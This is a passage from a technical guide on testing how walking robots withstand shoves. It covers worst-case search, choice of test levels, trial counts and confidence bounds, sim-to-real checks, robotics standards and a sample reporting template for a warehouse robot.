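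A likelihood-based search provides that order, but only if its model of field conditions is roughly right. Field records are weakest for rare, hard events, so the model may greatly underestimate how often hard shoves occur. The search will then avoid them and may miss the fall that is most likely in the warehouse.

The most likely failure can also account for only a small part of the total risk, which is why *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) estimates the overall probability of failure instead. If 1,000 other sequences are each half as likely as the most likely one, together they cause 500 times as many falls as it does.

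For the warehouse, the engineer can sensibly run the worst-case search first, within a budget, and then check how much each fall depends on exact timing. The engineer can run 200 altered versions of a failing sequence, shifting each disturbance by up to 0.1 s and changing its size by up to 10%. If the robot falls in 120 of them, a careless passer-by could plausibly cause the same fall. If it falls in only one, the original fall depended on timing that is unlikely to occur by chance.

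The engineer can then rank the remaining falls by estimated likelihood twice, once with normal tails and once with exponential tails, and include the wet ramp both times. Falls that rank high in both lists should come first. If a fall ranks high in only one list, its priority depends on how common hard shoves are, and the engineer needs a longer record to estimate that.

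## Choosing test levels, counting trials and reporting

A search finds particular ways to make the robot fall, but the warehouse's owner also needs to know how often it falls when people shove it. To measure that, an engineer repeats trials at several strengths, or levels, and counts the falls. A robot that survives shoves at the limit of 45 N·s will usually survive gentler ones, but there are exceptions, so testing only at the limit can miss some falls.

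### When a weaker disturbance does more harm

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, tested two learned controllers on the two-legged robot Cassie in simulation. Cassie had to walk at 0.4 m/s while a force of up to 40 N forwards or backwards and 20 N sideways pushed its body for one second out of every two. With the controller RPPO, Cassie withstood a 20 N sideways push while slowing down at 0.2 m/s, but a 10 N push in the same state made it fall. The robot Digit also sometimes recovered from a harder push than one that had toppled it. This could happen if, for example, a controller responds less stiffly to a small force than to a large one. Such cases are rare, but a tester who used only 20 N would have missed this one.

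The two controllers also had different weak directions. RPPO was weakest against pushes from behind and to one side, especially when the robot was walking slowly or backwards. The other controller, HZDES, was weaker against pushes from the front on that side. Testing only one of these directions would therefore have made the controller that handled it better look more robust than it was.

The choice of disturbance level can reverse a comparison. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added recovery software to a program that controls a simulated robot arm. In one test, the spot where the arm had to place an object moved 6 or 12 cm during the task. At 12 cm, the arm completed 77 of 90 tasks with the recovery software and 49 without it. At 6 cm, it completed 67 with the software and 79 without it. The paper's main results include the 12 cm cases, but the 6 cm cases appear only in an appendix.

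### What makes one test harder than another

A stronger push is not always more dangerous, so force alone can't show which of two tests is harder. The Cassie study compares tests by their almost safe sets, the starting states from which the robot almost never fails. Test X is more aggressive than test Y if X's almost safe set is smaller than Y's and lies entirely inside it. Any starting state that is almost safe under X is then also almost safe under Y.

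A strategy that causes more failures overall isn't necessarily harder from every starting condition. In simulated driving tests, Weng and colleagues had a lead car try to make the car behind run into it. A learned strategy for the lead car caused a collision in 40.7% of 1,000 runs and a scripted strategy in 16.4%. Yet in 7% of the starting conditions, the car behind was almost safe against the learned strategy but not against the scripted one, so neither strategy is more aggressive than the other under the definition. In one of these cases, the learned strategy changed lanes and braked too early, which gave the car behind time to stop, while the scripted strategy waited and caused a crash.

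A walking robot that survives a learned adversary may still fall to a simple random push, so a tester should use both. To check whether one set of disturbances, X, is more aggressive than another, Y, the tester can find X's almost safe set and run Y from states inside it. A single fall shows that X is not more aggressive. With two sets of pushes on Cassie, this check took 917 runs, while mapping Y's almost safe set from scratch took 3,061.

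#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Weng and colleagues also proved that, under one strong assumption, the order in which a tester tries disturbances doesn't change the average number of runs needed to reach a given stopping point, such as the first fall. This average is taken over every conceivable robot, and the result applies to tests that can use the same starting states and disturbances.

The assumption is that every conceivable behaviour is equally likely. A robot that fell under a 40 N push would then be no more likely than any other to fall under a 39 N push. If each of ten pushes, hard or soft, had an even chance of toppling an unknown robot, starting with the hardest would find a fall no sooner, on average, than starting with the softest.

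Trying hard pushes first usually saves time, because real robots obey the same physics and most fall more easily when pushed harder. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a tester who knows how robots usually behave no longer makes its assumption. But the theorem is a good reason not to test one controller only with the pushes that were worst for another. For example, the pushes that exposed RPPO's weakness would have been a poor test of HZDES.

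### Choosing the levels

For the warehouse shove, an engineer could choose levels as follows:

1. Run a pilot sweep of ten shoves at each of several widely spaced levels, such as 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 N·s, to find roughly where falls begin.
2. Choose at least one level below the limit, one at the limit and one above it, with extra levels where the success rate changes fastest.
3. Draw the moment of each shove at random within the robot's step, and draw its direction from those that the limit covers.
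4. Check that the success rates are not all close to 0% or 100%. If they are, add levels in between or extend the range.
5. Fix the levels and run the main trials with new random draws, using the same draws for every controller.

One disturbance in Yi and colleagues' LIBERO-Disturb benchmark failed the check in step 4. It knocks a randomly chosen object sideways at 0.3 to 0.6 m/s. The arm completed all 90 tasks with each of five versions of the software, so these 450 trials could not distinguish the versions. The knock never affects the object nearest the gripper, which may be why it caused no failures.

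A 100% success rate at every level up to the limit may be all the warehouse's owner needs, but comparing controllers or measuring the margin then requires testing above the limit.

Step 5 uses new draws to keep the pilot trials from biasing the final result. If the engineer picks a level because A happened to do much better than B there in the pilot, counting those trials will probably make A's advantage look larger than it is.

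### Reducing the results to one threshold

A threshold, such as the impulse a robot survives in 80% of trials, summarises results from several test levels in one number. In the *ADP* study, Lee and colleagues applied sudden speed changes of 1.5 to 4.5 m/s, in steps of 0.5 m/s, to a simulated humanoid from four directions. They defined the threshold as the largest impulse at which the average success rate stayed above 80%.

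Each step is 16.5 N·s for this robot. The threshold was 115.5 N·s with the paper's method and 99 N·s with the best competing one, so the reported improvement of 16.7% is exactly one step. The real difference could be anything from almost zero to almost 33 N·s. The competing method's threshold also conflicts with another result in the paper, in which its success rate is only 73.4% at 99 N·s. If its threshold is one step lower, at 82.5 N·s, the improvement is 40%.

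The invented controllers A and B show the same problem. The highest tested level with a success rate above 80% is 45 N·s for A and 30 N·s for B, making A's threshold 50% higher. Linear interpolation between the measured success rates gives thresholds of 48 and 36 N·s, making A's only 33% higher. Testing more levels between 30 and 60 N·s would give a better estimate.

A threshold also relies on the success rate falling steadily as the push gets harder, which it did not do for Cassie under RPPO. An average over directions can also hide a serious weakness. A robot that survives every push from three sides but only 20% of those from the fourth still averages 80%. Reports should therefore give the full set of success rates for each direction alongside any threshold. An 80% success rate is a convenient level for comparing controllers, but it is not safe for a robot in an aisle with people.

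### How many trials

If the robot survives every trial, the number of trials determines how low a fall rate the tester can claim. When the true chance of a fall is ε per trial, the chance of N trials without one is (1 − ε)^N. The tester chooses a small probability β and makes N large enough that (1 − ε)^N is at most β:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, this is −6.908 / −0.0202, or 341.9, so the robot must survive 342 trials.

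| Highest fall rate that the tester will accept (ε) | Trials without a fall, 95% confidence (β = 0.05) | Trials without a fall, 99.9% confidence (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 2% | 149 | 342 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

After 342 independent trials without a fall, with the starting state, shove, direction and timing drawn from a fixed distribution, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence that the robot falls in at most 2% of such trials. A robot with a higher fall rate would get through all 342 less than once in 1,000 attempts. The claim does not cover other disturbances, a different floor or a later version of the controller.

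The test measures falls per shove, not falls per hour. Converting one to the other requires field records of how often shoves of the tested strength occur. With a fall rate of 2%, a robot would fall about once in four years if the warehouse sees one such shove every four weeks, and about every seven weeks if it sees one a day.

The Cassie study uses the same formula but sets a stricter condition: each run must avoid a fall and also stay within the set of states that the test covers. Suppose every trial starts at 1 m/s or less, and one shove leaves the robot upright but walking at 1.5 m/s. That run fails the condition, because nobody has tested what a second shove would do at that speed.

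#### When the robot falls

The formula no longer applies after a fall. A tester who decides in advance to allow one fall needs 458 trials instead of 342 for the same claim. Restarting the count after each fall until the robot succeeds 342 times in a row is not valid, because a robot that falls in 2% of trials has about an 18% chance of doing so within 10,000 trials.

Comparing controllers requires a different calculation, because the number of trials needed depends on how far apart their success rates are. If controller A survives 90% of shoves and controller B survives 50%, about 20 trials each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If B survives 85%, the same chance of detection requires nearly 700 trials each.

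#### Stopping early on a real robot

Hundreds of trials are easy to run in simulation but expensive on hardware. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that lets a tester check the result after every real trial and stop at any point. In effect, the tester makes a series of bets against each possible fall rate, starting with a stake of 1 against each, and rules out a rate once the stake against it reaches 20, for 95% confidence.

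To test a fall rate of 20%, the tester can multiply the stake by 1.2 each time the robot stays up and by 0.2 each time it falls. If the true rate is 20%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. After 17 trials without a fall, the stake reaches 22 times its starting value, which rules out a 20% fall rate. The simple formula would need only 14 trials, but a single fall would end that test, whereas the tester can continue the betting test after a fall.

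Simulations help to choose the bets, but only real trials change the amount at stake, so a poor simulator can make the result less precise without invalidating it. With 30 or fewer trials, the ranges were on average about 32% narrower than those from other methods.

### Checking that the disturbance happened

A scheduled disturbance may never happen, so LIBERO-Disturb records separately whether a disturbance began, whether it had the intended physical effect and whether the robot completed its task. With the original program, the benchmark scheduled 801 disturbances, but only 631 began. Some did not begin because, for example, the arm never picked up the object that was supposed to slip. Checks confirmed the intended effect in 105 of the 801 cases, and there is no result either way for the other 696.

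No disturbance began in 170 of the 801 tasks. The original program completed 58.7% of all the tasks, but if it completed all 170 of those, it completed only 47.5% of the others.

Yi and colleagues also ran a control test with π0.5, a learned policy for robot arms. The policy completed 39 of 40 tasks under normal conditions and 39 of 40 with the disturbance software running but not disturbing anything, so the software itself apparently did not reduce performance. When the software was supposed to move a container during each task, the policy completed 36 of 40, but the container moved in only 22.

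In a control run for a walking robot, the engineer might attach the pushing device without pushing. The engineer should not discard a trial just because the logged impulse was smaller than planned. Giving way quickly may reduce the impulse a robot receives, so discarding those trials would remove some of its best recoveries. It is fairer to exclude only trials in which the shove never started, and to report how many there were.

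### Repeating simulated results on hardware

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, checked simulated failures on a real LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. The disturbances were patches of noise covering less than 10% of the camera image. From 600 disturbances, the team chose 30 that had made the simulated rover leave its track and 30 that had not. They ran each once on the real rover and compared that run with two simulated runs, because the simulator's results varied.

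| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover left the track in 95% of the comparisons where the simulated rover did, and in 28 of the 59 where the simulated rover stayed on. Some of the difference between simulation and reality may come from the real track's tighter turns. A low battery is a less likely cause, because the rover had to complete two undisturbed laps after every recharge.

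The same selection method would work for shoves on a walking robot, although these percentages do not apply there. If Sohail and colleagues had repeated only the simulated failures, they would have seen nearly perfect agreement and missed all 28 failures that the simulator had not predicted. An engineer should therefore repeat some simulated recoveries and some simulated falls on hardware.

A pendulum is a simple way to repeat a collision. A 40 kg weight released 5 cm above its lowest point reaches 1 m/s, so it matches the mass and speed of the trolley on the warehouse's limit sheet. Repeating a shove requires a device that can control the force for 0.4 s, such as a motor-driven pusher.

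### What the standards prescribe

Chen and Weng describe a pendulum test that follows WK86916, ASTM's work item on disturbances to legged robots. A swinging weight hits a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, while it runs the manufacturer's controller. The tester measures how far the robot's position and heading have changed once it is steady again. This measurement is useful even when the robot never falls. Chen and Weng demonstrate the statistics but do not set a required strength for the blow.

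ASTM opened the work item on 22 June 2023, and its entry listed no ballot as of February 2026. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* listed no active standards and only one proposal, WK86916. The published scope covers test methods, terminology and specifications but gives no forces.

ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced, was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* (2025). A year later, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft open for consultation. The standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. The illustrative robot would be covered because a navigation program also steers it. The standard's abstract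 gives no limits on forces or command changes.

Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. An engineer should check whether it also covers pushes. China has proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

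A standard that prescribed a blow of, say, 20 N·s would let buyers compare robots, but the warehouse would still need its own limit.

### A reporting template

A report needs one sheet for each class of disturbance. The sheet below covers shoves to the illustrative robot, with invented results for controller A. For a command test, the point of application would be where the command enters the system, such as the controller's input.

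| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot and controller | 50 kg, four legs, no load; controller A, unchanged throughout |
| Conditions | Simulated flat concrete, friction coefficient 0.7, walking at up to 1 m/s |
| Disturbance and unit | Sideways shove, impulse in N·s |
| Magnitude limit | 45 N·s, with a peak force of 150 N |
| Change over time | Rises for 0.1 s, holds for 0.2 s, falls for 0.1 s; other levels change only the force |
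| Point of application | Body, at hip height; half from the left, half from the right |
| Timing | Random moment within the robot's step |
| Source | 99 shoves recorded in the aisles over four weeks in March, the hardest 30 N·s |
| Margin | 1.5, because the record is short and misses the Christmas rush |
| Adversary's knowledge | None for random shoves; for the learned adversary, the robot's visible posture, 0.25 s late |
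| Adversary's budget | Up to three shoves and 75 N·s per minute |
| Failure | Any part of the body touches the ground within 10 s of a shove |
| Requirement, set before testing | At most 2% falls under random shoves at the limit, with 99.9% confidence |

The results sheet counts only trials in which the shove started, and notes separately that it failed to start in nine others.

| Test | Relation to the limit | Trials | Falls |
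|---|---|---|---|
| Random shoves, 15 N·s | Inside | 100 | 0 |
| Random shoves, 30 N·s | Inside | 342 | 0 |
| Random shoves, 45 N·s | At the limit | 200 | 20 |
| Random shoves, 60 N·s | Beyond | 100 | 60 |
| Learned adversary, up to 45 N·s per shove | Inside or at the limit | 200 | 52 |
| Real robot, repeats of 10 simulated falls at 45 N·s | At the limit | 10 | 9 |
| Real robot, repeats of 10 simulated recoveries at 45 N·s | At the limit | 10 | 2 |

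Controller A meets the 2% requirement at 30 N·s, the strength of the hardest recorded shove, but not at the limit, where the robot falls in 10% of trials (95% confidence interval about 6% to 15%). The owner can ask for a better controller or collect a longer record to find out whether the margin of 1.5 is larger than necessary. Lowering the limit to 30 N·s after seeing these results would turn a failure into a pass without changing the robot, so the sheet should also give the date the engineer set the limit.
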